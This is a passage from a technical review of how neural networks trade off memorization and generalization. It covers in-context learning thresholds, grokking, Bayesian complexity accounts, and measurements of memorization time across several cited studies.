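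Their network falls into the second group. For every K they tried between 500 and 50,000, c1 fell fast enough to make I_K(∞) finite, and the threshold of about 10,000 lies well inside that range. A rough estimate of capacity supports this. The feed-forward network has at least 300,000 or so weights, and each label takes one bit. At the 0.785 bits per weight that Song and Ye measured in small transformers, it could store about 230,000 labels. That rate comes from a different kind of network, but it would have to be more than twenty times too high for capacity to explain K*.

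"Capacity-constrained" is a slightly misleading name, because the clock can also run forever in a network with spare capacity, as long as c1 falls no faster than 1/t. Nguyen and Reddy give the example of very uneven data, in which a pair's frequency is proportional to 1/rank^α. If α is 1 or less, rare pairs that the network has not memorized account for most of the loss, so some error always remains to drive copying. *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Singh, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reports results that agree with this, from larger transformers trained on images of handwritten characters. In-context learning appeared late at α = 1 and did not appear at all at α = 2.

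### Tests of the threshold

Nguyen and Reddy drew six predictions from the minimal model, three of them about the threshold, and tested all six on the full one-layer transformer.

For the first, they trained the transformer with many combinations of N and K. At each context length, accuracy on new items rose sharply at some K, and they located K* by fitting an S-shaped curve. K* grew as N^1.41, against a predicted exponent of 1.43. This is the best evidence for the theory, because the prediction came from a separate experiment on a feed-forward network that was never given a context. The match is closer than the precision of the prediction justifies, since the memorization exponent is given only as about 0.7, and values from 0.65 to 0.75 would predict an exponent between 1.33 and 1.54. Still, a capacity explanation gives no obvious reason for K* to depend on context length, since the network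 has the same K labels to store whatever the context length.

The theory also predicts an effect of label balance. Each label in the context is normally random, so one label is usually somewhat more common than the other. The target is one of the context items, so it is more likely to have the common label. With 100 items, choosing the majority label is correct about 54% of the time. Because using the labels gives this small advantage, training pushes w up from zero before β has grown.

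If every context has exactly 50 labels of each kind, the advantage disappears. In the equation for w, e^β is replaced by e^β − 1, which is zero at β = 0, so neither w nor β has any initial push. Small differences in the starting weights then decide whether both grow, which leads to copying, or both become negative. If both become negative, the network avoids the matching item and predicts the opposite of what the other items suggest. This is a poor solution, but it uses a little information, because when the matching item's label is +1, the other 99 items include 50 labels of −1 and only 49 of +1.

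Nguyen and Reddy trained about 20 seeds at each K on balanced sequences of 100 items, and counted a run as successful if its final accuracy on new items was above 75%. Far fewer runs succeeded than with ordinary sequences, and the threshold was much higher. Even with 31,336 pairs, about three times the usual threshold, many runs never learned to copy, and some got stuck at middling accuracy. Balancing the labels doesn't change how many the network has to store, so capacity doesn't easily explain this result either.

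The third prediction is that at a K near the threshold, some runs generalize and others don't, which is the split that Kirsch and colleagues had seen. Different seeds give different values of β0 and therefore of T_gen, so T_gen is below I_K(∞) for some seeds and above it for others. This doesn't yet explain why so few runs generalize late.

That follows from the way the clock slows down. As an illustration, suppose c1 decays exponentially and the clock stops at 250 units:

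| T_gen for this seed | When copying appears |
|---|---|
| 150 | 229 |
| 200 | 402 |
| 240 | 805 |
| 249 | 1,380 |
| 251 | never |

A run waits more than 1,000 units only if its T_gen is within 2% of the limit. Few seeds fall in that narrow range, so nearly every run either learns to copy fairly early or never does. The exponential decay is invented for this example, but any clock that gradually stops has a similar effect.

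Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 seeds close to the threshold, at K = 9,666, for up to roughly 450,000 steps. As predicted, the runs split into two groups. One group learned to copy early in training, the other had not learned by the end, and few runs fell in between. If the failed runs were just slow, more runs should have succeeded throughout training, right up to the last step.

### Tests of the learning time

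Two more predictions concern T_gen alone. To measure it without interference from memorization, Nguyen and Reddy drew a new set of pairs at every training step, which makes K effectively infinite. They recorded when accuracy on new items first passed 95%, using at least about 100 seeds for each context length.

The median time grew in proportion to N, as the formula predicts. Repeating the test on a two-layer transformer, with at least 29 seeds per context length, gave the same proportionality.

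The times also had a long tail at every context length, with a few runs taking much longer than the rest. The theory predicts this because β0 appears in an exponent. If β0 varies symmetrically between seeds, e^(−β0) varies much more upwards than downwards. This is the weakest of the six tests, because learning that begins on a nearly flat stretch of the loss and then accelerates tends to produce a long tail whether or not this theory is correct.

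### Why copying later fades

A network that has learned to copy can still lose the ability. Singh, Chan and colleagues discovered this by training for up to 50 million steps, compared with 500,000 in earlier work. In-context learning appeared and peaked, then in-weights learning slowly replaced it while the training loss kept falling.

In the minimal model, this happens when weight decay is stronger on the attention part than on the feed-forward part. After the network has learned to copy, the loss is approximately

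c3·e^(−w) + (λ_w/2)·w²

where λ_w is the strength of weight decay on w. The factor c3 is the average of e^(−z), with z the feed-forward logit in favor of the correct label. It is about 1 before the network has memorized anything and shrinks as memorizing proceeds. Copying makes memorizing very slow, because the error left to learn from is multiplied by e^(−w). At w = 5.2, the error is about 180 times smaller. But memorizing doesn't stop, and each pair it stores makes copying a little less useful.

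Weight decay lowers w and the remaining error raises it, and the two effects balance where w·e^w = c3/λ_w. With λ_w = 0.001, w is 5.2 when c3 is 1, 3.4 when c3 is 0.1, 1.7 when c3 is 0.01, and 0.6 when c3 is 0.001, by which time copying has nearly disappeared. If the feed-forward part is equally confident about every item, its own logit rises from 0 to 6.9 over the same period. The total logit therefore rises from 5.2 to 7.5, so the network becomes more certain of the training answers while losing its ability to handle new items.

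Without weight decay on w, it keeps growing, ever more slowly, and copying persists. Nguyen and Reddy tried a range of weight decays on the attention layer of their transformer and found that stronger decay made copying fade sooner. Some runs with the strongest decay never learned to copy, and copying did not fade before training ended when the decay was weakest.

Their remaining prediction links the two kinds of error while copying lasts. When the target is in the context, the loss is about e^(−w). When it isn't, the attention part latches onto whichever item happens to be most similar to the target. Half the time that item has the right label and the loss is negligible. The other half, the network is confidently wrong and the loss is about w. The average is w/2, so

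in-weights loss ≈ −½ × ln(in-context loss).

For example, an in-context loss of 0.01 should go with an in-weights loss of 2.3, much worse than the 0.69 from guessing. Once copying has faded, the same relation should hold with the two losses swapped. In runs where copying did fade, the measured losses followed these curves closely. The argument behind the formula is rough, but the formula has no adjustable constants and depends directly on the assumption that the two parts add their logits.

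The explanation for fading only partly fits the larger transformers of Singh, Chan and colleagues. When they applied weight decay to the attention layers alone, in-context learning still faded. When they applied it to the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store memorized facts, it faded less. Both results are consistent with the minimal model. However, in-context learning also faded in their networks without any weight decay, which shouldn't happen in the minimal model. Singh, Chan and colleagues suspect that attention never picks out the matching item perfectly, so memorizing always gives a slightly lower loss. The minimal model leaves this out, since its attention can become arbitrarily sharp. Nguyen and Reddy suggest that weight decay affects several parts of a large network at once, which may account for puzzling results in such networks, but this can't explain fading without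 weight decay.

### Limits of the theory

The most obvious limit is the scale of the tests, all but one of which used only a one-layer network. The task is also artificial, with random items, two labels and a clear distinction between copying and memorizing. Nguyen and Reddy note that more natural tasks may lack this distinction and that larger models may contain many competing parts. The mathematics assumes that K is much larger than N and that different items have nothing in common. But items of only 63 numbers can be similar by chance, which becomes a problem when the context is long enough, and Nguyen and Reddy did not work out how long that is.

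The exponent of 0.7 was measured on one kind of feed-forward network. The theory explains how K* follows from the exponent, but not why it is 0.7, and a different architecture might have a different exponent and so a different law for K*. The theory also leaves out a constant factor, so it can't predict from first principles that the threshold for 100 items will be near 10,000 pairs. The efficiency theory doesn't predict the value of D_crit either. Unlike the efficiency theory, though, the learning-speed theory predicts how the threshold moves.

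The learning-speed theory also doesn't explain grokking in the usual sense, because in the minimal model a network that has memorized everything never goes on to generalize. The efficiency theory uses weight decay to explain why some networks do, but weight decay doesn't always have that effect. Kirsch and colleagues tried weight decays of up to 1.0 in settings where their transformer memorized because it had too few tasks, and they never saw grokking.

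The assumption most open to doubt is that the two parts are independent. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a network in which they clearly are not. The network, which had two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, learned to label handwritten characters. It first copied labels from the context and later switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it remembered the right label but needed to see that label somewhere in the context. Both strategies used the same second layer, and only the first layer changed when the network switched.

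Sharing a layer changed how quickly copying developed. In Nguyen and Reddy's model, copying develops fastest when there is nothing to memorize, because c1 then stays at 1/2. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues found the opposite. When they shuffled the labels from one sequence to the next, so that only copying could work, copying was hard for their network to learn. The network learned it quickly once they gave it the second layer of a network that had already settled on the hybrid strategy. The slower hybrid strategy therefore helped copying develop in that network, and comparing separately measured learning times for the two would have given the wrong answer.

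The claim that speed sets the threshold has held up better than the claim of independence. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found two thresholds in a two-layer transformer. The lower one moved when they changed how fast the network learned either solution. They attribute the upper one to limited capacity.

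## The Bayesian theory and thresholds that do not come from speed

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found a single threshold that speed did not obviously explain, three years before Gibson and colleagues separated their two thresholds. In their experiments, each task is a hidden list of eight weights. Each input is a list of eight numbers, and its output is the sum of those numbers weighted by the task's weights, plus some noise. The network sees up to 16 inputs with their outputs and has to predict the outputs. Training uses K fixed tasks but fresh inputs and noise in every sequence, so the network can memorize the tasks but not the sequences.

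There are two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the hidden task is one of the K training tasks. It averages them, giving each a weight proportional to e^(−2 × the task's total squared error on the examples so far). A task with a squared error of 1 therefore gets about 400 times the weight of a task with a squared error of 4. The generalizing predictor is ridge regression, which fits coefficients directly to the examples, with a slight pull towards zero. The memorizing predictor has the lowest possible training loss at every K, so a network that behaves like ridge regression has not fully minimized its training loss.

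With up to about 64 tasks, an eight-layer transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor, and with more tasks it moved gradually towards ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues then increased the number of training sequences without adding tasks. The extra sequences made the network more like the memorizing predictor when there were 16,384 tasks or fewer, but more like ridge regression when there were 32,768 or more. For a smaller, four-layer transformer, the effect of extra sequences reversed between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks.

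They doubted that the networks above the threshold were just undertrained. In the small transformer, the step at which the network stopped approaching ridge regression and turned towards memorizing grew as K^0.47 up to 1,024 tasks. By that law, four times as many tasks should only about double the number of steps before the turn, but no turn appeared, even in runs of 2 million steps. However, the learning rate fell towards zero during these runs, which could have stopped the networks from learning before they turned.

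### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain the same behavior as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In Bayesian inference, the odds between two hypotheses start from a prior preference and shift towards whichever predicts the data better. Here the hypotheses are the two predictors. The prior favors the simpler one, which is usually the generalizing predictor, and the training data favor the memorizing one. The network's output is a weighted average:

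prediction = p × M + (1 − p) × G, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−η))

η = γ · t^(1−α) · ΔL − ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β)

- M and G are the outputs of the memorizing and generalizing predictors, p is the weight on M, and η is the logarithm of the odds in favor of M.
- t is the number of training steps.
- ΔL is the loss advantage, the amount by which M's average loss on the training tasks is lower than G's.
- C_M and C_G are the complexities of the two predictors, in bits. In theory, complexity is the length of the shortest program that does the job. Nobody can compute that in general, so Wurgaft and colleagues compress each predictor's code and stored data and use the size of the smallest file.
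- α, β and γ are constants fitted to the network's outputs. They set how quickly the value of further training diminishes, how strongly complexity counts, and the overall scale of the evidence.

An ideal learner would use every sequence fully, so its evidence would grow in proportion to t. Wurgaft and colleagues assume that a network's loss falls as a power of training time, as it does in many experiments, and derive from this that its evidence grows more slowly, as t^(1−α).

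### Why more tasks delay memorization

The complexity penalty stays fixed during training while the evidence for M grows. The network therefore starts near G and switches when η reaches zero:

t_switch = [ln 2 · (C_M^β − C_G^β) / (γ · ΔL)]^(1/(1−α))

Adding tasks delays the switch in two ways. The memorizing predictor needs a longer table, so C_M grows. Its loss advantage also shrinks, because picking out the right task from more candidates takes more of the context, and because a dense enough set of training tasks is nearly the same as the set of all tasks.

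As an example with invented constants, let α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and γ = 0.19. Suppose the generalizing program takes 10,000 bits and the memorizing program takes 10,000 bits plus 256 bits per task.

| Number of tasks (K) | Complexity penalty | Loss advantage (ΔL) | Switch at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.90 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 256 | 4.56 | 0.08 | 90,000 |

Quadrupling the number of tasks makes the wait nine times as long. The larger penalty alone would make it nearly six times as long, because at α = 0.5 the wait is proportional to the square of the ratio of penalty to loss advantage. With 256 tasks, the weight on the memorizing predictor is about 5% at step 10,000, 50% at step 90,000 and 99% at step 360,000.

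Wurgaft and colleagues predicted and observed this faster-than-linear growth, but under the formula, growth stays faster than linear only if the loss advantage, ΔL, shrinks quickly enough as K increases. With these constants and a fixed ΔL, the wait would eventually grow only as the square root of K, because the penalty grows as K^0.25. If ΔL reaches zero, the wait becomes infinite, and the network generalizes however long it trains.

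This account differs from that of Raventós and colleagues on what happens above their threshold. Wurgaft and colleagues trained networks on 256 and 512 regression tasks and saw them approach both predictors at once, but the memorizing one faster. Networks can approach both because they start far from both. Raventós and colleagues measured only the distance from ridge regression, which doesn't show the faster approach to the memorizing predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues think the switch would probably come at every K they tried, perhaps after very long training. In that case, the observed threshold would only reflect how long the networks were trained.

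### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula in three settings:

- In "balls and urns", the network sees balls drawn from one of K urns and predicts the color of the next. The generalizing predictor counts the colors so far and adds one to each count.
- The regression setting is close to that of Raventós and colleagues.
- The classification setting adapts Nguyen and Reddy's copying task, with noise added to the items.

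They varied the length of the context, the dimension of the task and the width of the network, which gave 72 combinations. For each combination they trained 11 networks, with K between 4 and 4,096, and fitted only three constants, α, β and γ, to all 11. The fits were close, with an average R² of 0.97 for regression, agreement of 0.92 for classification and rank correlation of 0.97 for balls and urns.

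Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the combinations of t and K, and describe its predictions as almost perfect on the rest too. But their average scores combine fitted and held-out points, and the held-out points lie on the same grid. The predictions were less accurate when they extended training to 2 million steps with 256 urns and 10 million with 512. Both networks departed from the predicted switching times as their progress towards memorizing slowed. In three of the classification conditions, the formula worked only after they multiplied the size of the generalizing program by five, so the compressed size of a program is evidently only a rough measure of how simple a solution is for a transformer.

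Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, avoid fitted constants by deriving how much data each solution needs in the balls-and-urns setting. With V colors, the memorizing solution has to estimate K(V − 1) probabilities. The best possible learner's excess loss is then about

K(V − 1) / (2 × number of balls seen in training)

With 512 urns, 32 colors and 128 balls per sequence, the memorizing solution needs about 6,200 sequences to get within 0.01 of the best loss, and doubling the number of urns doubles this. The amount of data the generalizing solution needs depends on the number of colors but not on the number of urns. The transformers trained on this task followed both predictions closely.

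Cagnetta and Christensen find that the data needed to memorize grows linearly with K, whereas Wurgaft and colleagues find that training time grows faster than linearly. The two results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Cagnetta and Christensen trained on corpora of fixed size and could use the best checkpoint from each run, so they measured how much data a network needs. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how many steps a network takes on a stream of fresh sequences, and a network that learns less and less from each sequence needs more sequences than the minimum.

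### Two thresholds in one network

In both of these theories, a network with enough data and training ends up memorizing whenever that lowers its training loss. Gibson and colleagues looked for a number of tasks above which the network never memorizes. Each of their tasks is a Markov chain, a random process with ten states in which the next state depends only on the current one. A two-layer transformer receives a sequence from one of K chains and predicts the next state. It can count how often each state followed the current one earlier in the sequence, which works for any chain, or it can identify the chain and use the transition probabilities it has memorized.

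The lower threshold, K1*, is about 94 chains. Below it the network memorizes without ever learning the general method, and above it the network generalizes first. Near the threshold, 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds either generalized early or failed to do so within 50,000 steps, as in Nguyen and Reddy's experiments. Gibson and colleagues then changed the speed of each solution separately:

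- They scaled down the gradient for one part of the generalizing mechanism. This slowed its learning but left the network's architecture, and so its capacity, unchanged. K1* roughly doubled.
- They sped up memorizing by telling the network which chain each sequence came from. K1* rose about tenfold.

The slowed gradient is the cleaner test, because telling the network which chain it is seeing also removes the need to identify the chain. That changes the difficulty of the memorizing solution as well as its speed.

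Above K1*, the network generalizes first and may memorize later. The wait between the two grew roughly as 1/(K2* − K)², with K2* at about 7,000 chains. By that formula, the wait at 6,300 chains is about 25 times the wait at 3,500. Gibson and colleagues also estimated the threshold by measuring the fraction of chains that each network memorized and extending the trend to zero, which it reached at about 5,000 chains. They did not observe the threshold, since the loss was still falling slowly in the largest runs. A wait that increases very steeply but stays finite could look much the same as one that becomes infinite at K2*.

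To find out what sets the threshold K2*, Gibson and colleagues built a smaller network that contained only the memorizing mechanism. Its encoder summarizes the sequence as a list of numbers, and its decoder turns this summary into transition probabilities. Removing one layer from the decoder lowered the threshold tenfold, whereas adding a layer to the encoder hardly changed it. The threshold also grew about exponentially with the length of the summary, until the summary was long enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities. They therefore conclude that K2* is likely due to limited expressivity, meaning the range of functions the network can represent.

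The vanishing loss advantage in the Bayesian formula is a less convincing explanation for K2*. Each chain has 90 free probabilities, so 7,000 chains cover the possibilities very sparsely, and knowing the exact list of chains should still lower the loss a great deal. But the case for expressivity depends on a simplified network and two extrapolations, so it is weaker than the case for speed at K1*.

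A threshold can also arise without solutions competing on learning speed. *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (Bai and Huang, 2026) solves the training dynamics of a one-layer network with linear attention, a simplified form of attention that makes the loss a quadratic function of the weights. With weight decay, this loss has a single minimum, and training reaches it from any starting point. For inputs of ten numbers, the network has 110 relevant weights. When trained on 10 sequences, each from a different task, it fitted them almost perfectly but got worse on new tasks. With 100 sequences, it improved on new tasks throughout training. This difference persists in the limit of infinite training time, so learning speed can't explain it.

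### Does generalization time ignore the number of tasks?

The speed theory and the simplest crossover calculation both assume that the time to generalize does not depend on dataset size. Gibson and colleagues found that it did not depend on K above K1*, and Raventós and colleagues found that learning curves above their threshold closely resembled those of a network with unlimited tasks. But the assumption fails in modular arithmetic, where generalization comes much sooner on larger datasets.

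Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, offer a theoretical reason for doubt. They analyze a one-layer network with linear attention that learns regression tasks from two families. Each family varies along several directions, some of which both families share. The shared directions get twice the training signal, so the network learns them first, and this speeds up the rest. If κ is the fraction of each family's directions that are shared, the long initial plateau shrinks by the factor

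(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

compared with a single family that covers all the directions equally. The factor is lowest at κ ≈ 0.17, where the plateau is about 17% shorter. It is 1 when the families share nothing or everything.

"Diversity" here refers to the structure of the tasks. Kwon and colleagues do not vary the number of training tasks, so their result doesn't directly contradict the assumption. The effect is also modest. If memorization time grows as K^0.7, as Nguyen and Reddy measured for their task, a 17% cut in generalization time would lower K* by about a quarter. However, adding tasks of a new kind may change both memorization time and generalization time, so a researcher who does this should measure both.

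### Comparing the three theories

The efficiency, speed and Bayesian theories all predict that adding examples or tasks favors generalizing, because memorizing then requires a larger parameter norm in the efficiency theory, more training time in the speed theory and a longer program in the Bayesian theory. The theories differ on what happens afterwards.

| | Efficiency | Speed | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
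| Typical order of events | Memorize, then generalize | The faster solution wins and suppresses the other | Generalize, then memorize |
| Much longer training | Ends at the more efficient solution | Rarely changes the winner | Favors memorizing while it has a loss advantage |
| Slower learning of the generalizing solution only | Same final outcome, later | Higher threshold | No term for this in the formula |
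| Stronger weight decay | Same threshold | No direct role | Can act only through the fitted constants |

The Bayesian formula does not explain grokking, because it gives no reason for the network to memorize first. When both solutions fit the training data perfectly, ΔL is close to zero, so the formula favors the simpler solution from the start.

Weight decay is a harder case for all three. Raventós and colleagues increased it over three orders of magnitude and found that the threshold fell steadily, although performance also got worse. The efficiency theory predicts no change in D_crit, but it assumes that both solutions can fit the training data equally well. In the regression task, memorizing always has a lower loss. A network that minimizes loss plus weight decay should then memorize only if

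ΔL > (λ/2) × (P_M² − P_G²)

where P_M and P_G are the parameter norms of the two solutions. If P_M grows with K, a larger λ makes this fail at a smaller K, which agrees with the observed direction. So this result does not refute the efficiency theory, but it does limit the claim that weight decay leaves the threshold alone.

This inequality resembles the Bayesian formula, with norm in place of complexity, but neither side grows with training time. A long run could therefore distinguish the two theories. One could train regression networks with a fixed weight decay and a K just above the threshold for several times the switching time that the Bayesian formula predicts. The networks should keep generalizing if the efficiency account is right, but memorize if the Bayesian formula is. The learning rate would have to stay high enough for the networks to keep changing.

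Slowing the gradient of one mechanism, as Gibson and colleagues did, can distinguish speed from the other two explanations. If expressivity sets K2*, slowing the generalizing mechanism should leave K2* unchanged even as K1* moves. If the efficiency theory is right, the same intervention in modular addition should delay grokking without changing D_crit.

Changing the training tasks can delay memorization even when their number, K, stays fixed. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, analyze kernel regression, which combines fixed features and so cannot develop new circuits. As it gets more regression data, it first learns the average training task, then approximately the generalizing solution, and finally the details that distinguish the training tasks from a random Gaussian sample. In their account, the generalizing solution is a partly learned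 version of the memorizing one. They then removed some of those details from the tasks used to train transformers, and memorization came substantially later. The Bayesian formula can explain this delay only if the change made the memorizing solution more complex or reduced its loss advantage, and both can be measured for the altered tasks. If neither changes enough, the number of tasks is only a proxy for the statistics that the network has to learn to memorize them.

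## Experiments that measure memorization by itself

The efficiency, speed and Bayesian theories all assume that memorizing gets harder as a dataset grows. Ordinary training is a poor test of this because it mixes memorizing with learning the rule. To isolate memorizing, researchers assign each training input a random label, keep the labels fixed, and train the network as usual. Knowing some of the labels doesn't help predict the others, so the network can fit them only by memorizing.

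*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski et al., 2017) defined memorization as what networks do when trained on noise. Random labels also let researchers calculate how much there is to memorize. With V equally likely labels, each one takes log2 V bits, so D examples take D × log2 V bits.

### The norm needed to memorize

Varma and colleagues tested the efficiency theory's claim that a larger dataset raises the norm needed for memorizing but not for generalizing. They used addition modulo 113 and networks that each contained only one kind of solution. To get memorizing networks, they trained on random labels and assumed all of the final norm went into memorizing. To get generalizing networks, they trained on large sets of real sums and checked that more than 95% of the logits' size came from the cosine terms of the known algorithm.

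The researchers could not set a trained network's logits in advance, so they varied the weight decay, random seed and dataset size, and recorded each run's norm and correct-answer logit. They then sorted the runs into six groups by logit and plotted norm against dataset size within each group. The norm rose with dataset size for the memorizing networks and stayed flat for the generalizing ones, as the theory predicts.

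Individual runs scatter widely around these curves. Among the generalizing networks, the scatter is so wide that networks with larger norms don't appear to have larger logits. Larger norms do go with larger logits among runs that share a seed and a dataset size and differ only in weight decay. The norms of memorizing networks vary even more, and a few memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones.

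The flat curve also has no data near the efficiency threshold, D_crit, because the generalizing networks were trained on datasets well above that size. Locating D_crit therefore requires assuming that the curve stays flat for smaller datasets. This is reasonable because the cosine formula does not depend on the number of training examples, but the experiment doesn't test it.

### The time needed to memorize

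Song and Ye used random labels to measure time instead of norm. Their task was division modulo a prime p, and they trained on half of the p(p − 1) possible pairs. Their main experiment used ten primes, from p = 97 (4,656 training pairs) to p = 139 (9,591). Generalization time, T_gen, was the first epoch at which test accuracy on this task reached 99%. Memorization time, T_mem, was the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 99% on a random dataset with the same number of examples and bits per label. They trained two-layer transformers of many sizes for up to 5,000 epochs, with ten seeds for each combination of size and prime.

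Memorization time depended on how full the network was. Song and Ye call this the capacity fraction:

f = (D × log2 V) / (0.785 × number of weights)

The top is the number of bits in the labels, and the bottom is roughly the number of bits the network can hold. Results from datasets of different sizes fell close to a single curve:

T_mem ≈ 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs

When the dataset fills a fraction f = 0.05 of the network's capacity, memorizing it takes about 21 epochs, and doubling the dataset raises this to 37. At f = 0.2, memorizing takes 111 epochs, and doubling the dataset raises this to about 1,030. The extra training time needed to memorize more data therefore depends heavily on how much unused capacity the network has.

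Song and Ye propose a simplified model to explain the exponential. An update that helps the network fit one example can disturb the examples it has already stored. The model assumes that protecting each stored example removes a small share q of every update. With D examples, the fraction of each update that remains is (1 − q)^D, or about e^(−qD), so learning slows exponentially as D grows. Because q is smaller in a larger network, the number of examples per weight matters. The model gives roughly the right exponent, but only with a value of q that they chose after seeing the measurements.

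The exponent depends on the training procedure as well as on the network and the dataset. In a separate set of runs, it fell from 17.6 with batches of 512 to 7.2 with full batches.

The formula is least reliable near the top of its range, at f ≈ 0.5. Song and Ye dropped 1,076 of 4,400 runs because they had not memorized their data within 5,000 epochs. Leaving out these slow runs makes the average time too short. When they extended two runs at f = 0.49, the runs took 10,416 and 11,724 epochs, about four times the formula's prediction. None of four runs at f = 0.56 and f = 0.60 finished within 30,000 epochs. At these values of f, it is hard to tell whether a network has run out of capacity or is just very slow.

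### A prime beyond which grokking should stop

On these division tasks, a network should grok only if T_mem is shorter than T_gen. Song and Ye say that networks of a given size grok consistently when every seed shows a delay.

For a fixed prime, larger networks do both things faster. Song and Ye fitted one law to each time, using only capacity fractions above 0.22 for both fits:

T_mem ≈ 2.94 × e^(15.5f)

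T_gen ≈ 8.02 × 10^8 × p^(−0.45) × (number of weights)^(−1.11)

Adding 1% more weights shortens memorization by about 15.5f percent and generalization by 1.11 percent. In a nearly full network, memorizing speeds up more, so it can catch up with generalizing as the network grows. Once f falls below 1.11/15.5, or about 0.072, generalizing speeds up more. Memorizing therefore has its best chance of being faster at f = 0.072, where it takes about 9 epochs at every prime. The generalization time at that point depends on the prime:

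| Prime | Training pairs | Epochs to memorize | Epochs to generalize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 6,328 | 9 | 28 |
| 139 | 9,591 | 9 | 15 |
| 168 (predicted limit) | about 14,000 | 9 | 9 |
| 197 | 19,306 | 9 | 6 |

For primes above about 168, generalizing is faster at every network size, so no network should grok consistently. Song and Ye resampled the ten primes and got a 95% interval of 149 to 193 for this threshold, which corresponds to about 11,000 to 18,500 training pairs.

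When they trained networks at larger primes, they found five exceptions above 168, each a network size at which all ten seeds grokked. Three were at p = 173, one at 181 and one at 191, with none at 193, 197 or 199. The range of sizes at which networks consistently grokked shrank as the dataset grew, which is the theory's main prediction, but there was no sharp limit at 168.

Much of the apparent disappearance also depends on the strict definition of consistent grokking, which requires a delay in every seed. Adding seeds can therefore only make consistent grokking rarer. At p = 197, a network with 3.3 million weights failed the test even though eight of ten seeds showed a delay of one or two epochs. The same size passed in a separate experiment with five seeds.

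That experiment also measured both times directly at six primes from 173 to 197. The average curves crossed at all six, although the fitted laws predict no crossing at any of them. At 197, the crossing disappeared in 16% of resamplings. The mismatch with the laws isn't surprising, because they were fitted to networks at least 22% full and the predicted limit concerns networks about 7% full.

The limit is also sensitive to how Song and Ye score memorization. They measured training accuracy with dropout on, which randomly disables parts of the network. Measuring it with dropout off made T_mem 2 to 14 times shorter. Even halving T_mem throughout would raise the predicted limit from 168 to about 213.

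Changing the prime p changes the task and the number of possible labels as well as the dataset size. Song and Ye got better evidence about the effect of data by keeping p at 197 and changing only the fraction of pairs used for training. The smallest tested network that grokked in all five seeds had 3.3 million weights when trained on 50% of the pairs, and about 760,000, 210,000 and 110,000 when trained on 40%, 30% and 25%. Smaller datasets therefore let smaller networks memorize before they generalize, as a comparison of the two speeds predicts.

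### Fewer epochs but more steps

In Song and Ye's experiments, a larger dataset needs more epochs to memorize. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the opposite. They trained convolutional networks, a standard type for images, on between 3,125 and 50,000 small photographs with ten possible labels assigned at random. With a fixed batch size, the number of epochs needed to reach 95% training accuracy followed

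epochs = a + b/D

where a is 34.7 and b is about 75,000. The network therefore memorized an image after fewer presentations when it had more unrelated images to memorize as well.

This sounds as if memorizing gets easier with more data, but an epoch is also longer on a larger dataset. With batch size B, an epoch takes D/B steps, so

steps = (a + b/D) × D/B = (aD + b)/B

Attri and Guth used B = 108, which gives:

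| Images | Epochs to 95% | Steps to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 59 | 1,700 |
| 12,500 | 41 | 4,700 |
| 50,000 | 36 | 16,800 |

Memorizing sixteen times as many images takes about ten times as many steps, and each image needs fewer presentations.

Converted to steps, the formula gives a fixed 700 or so steps plus a third of a step per image. The fixed part hardly changed when Attri and Guth used the true labels or replaced the photographs with random pixels, since b stayed between 72,000 and 78,000. They interpret the fall in epochs as the dataset grows as a sign that learning some examples makes it easier to learn unrelated ones. The fall would fit equally well if training needs around 700 steps to get started whatever the data, which may be the case, because 700 steps is 24 epochs on the smallest dataset and only 1.5 on the largest.

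In another experiment, they increased the batch size in proportion to the dataset, which kept the number of steps per epoch constant. A fixed start-up cost in steps would then also be a fixed number of epochs, and the advantage of larger datasets should disappear. With random labels, the number of epochs still fell as the dataset grew. But they also raised the learning rate, which could have shortened the start-up, so the result doesn't settle the question. Raising only the batch size would be a cleaner test. They also ran each setting only once, so the formula fits two constants to five points, each from a single run.

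The number of epochs doesn't always fall as the dataset grows, either. Arpit and colleagues trained fully connected networks and counted the epochs they took to reach 100% training accuracy. The count rose with dataset size, and it rose much more with noise inputs than with real images.

### Why the growth laws differ

The exponent of 0.7 that Nguyen and Reddy found also comes from random labels . Together with the linear growth that Bonnaire and colleagues found in diffusion models, that makes four growth laws, which are easiest to compare at a fixed batch size:

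| Network and data | Epochs to memorize | Steps to memorize |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, random numbers | Fall as D^(−0.3) | D^0.7 |
| Convolutional network, photographs | Fall from 59 to 36 | From D^0.6 to D^0.96 |
| Diffusion model, faces | Constant | D |
| Transformer, random symbols | Grow as e^(11.1f) | D × e^(11.1f) |

The most striking disagreement, over whether memorizing a larger dataset takes more or less training, comes from differences in units. In all four laws, the number of steps rises with dataset size. The powers for the convolutional network are the local log-log slopes of aD + b at the two ends of the range. A single power law through those end points would have an exponent of 0.83, fairly close to 0.7.

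The range of the data explains some of the rest. Near any dataset size D, the transformer's law is approximately D^(1 + 11.1f), where f is the fraction of the network that is full. This gives D^1.2 when the network is 2% full, close to the linear growth in diffusion models, and D^5.4 when it is 40% full. An experimenter with a large network and a small dataset could therefore find nearly linear growth and miss the steep part.

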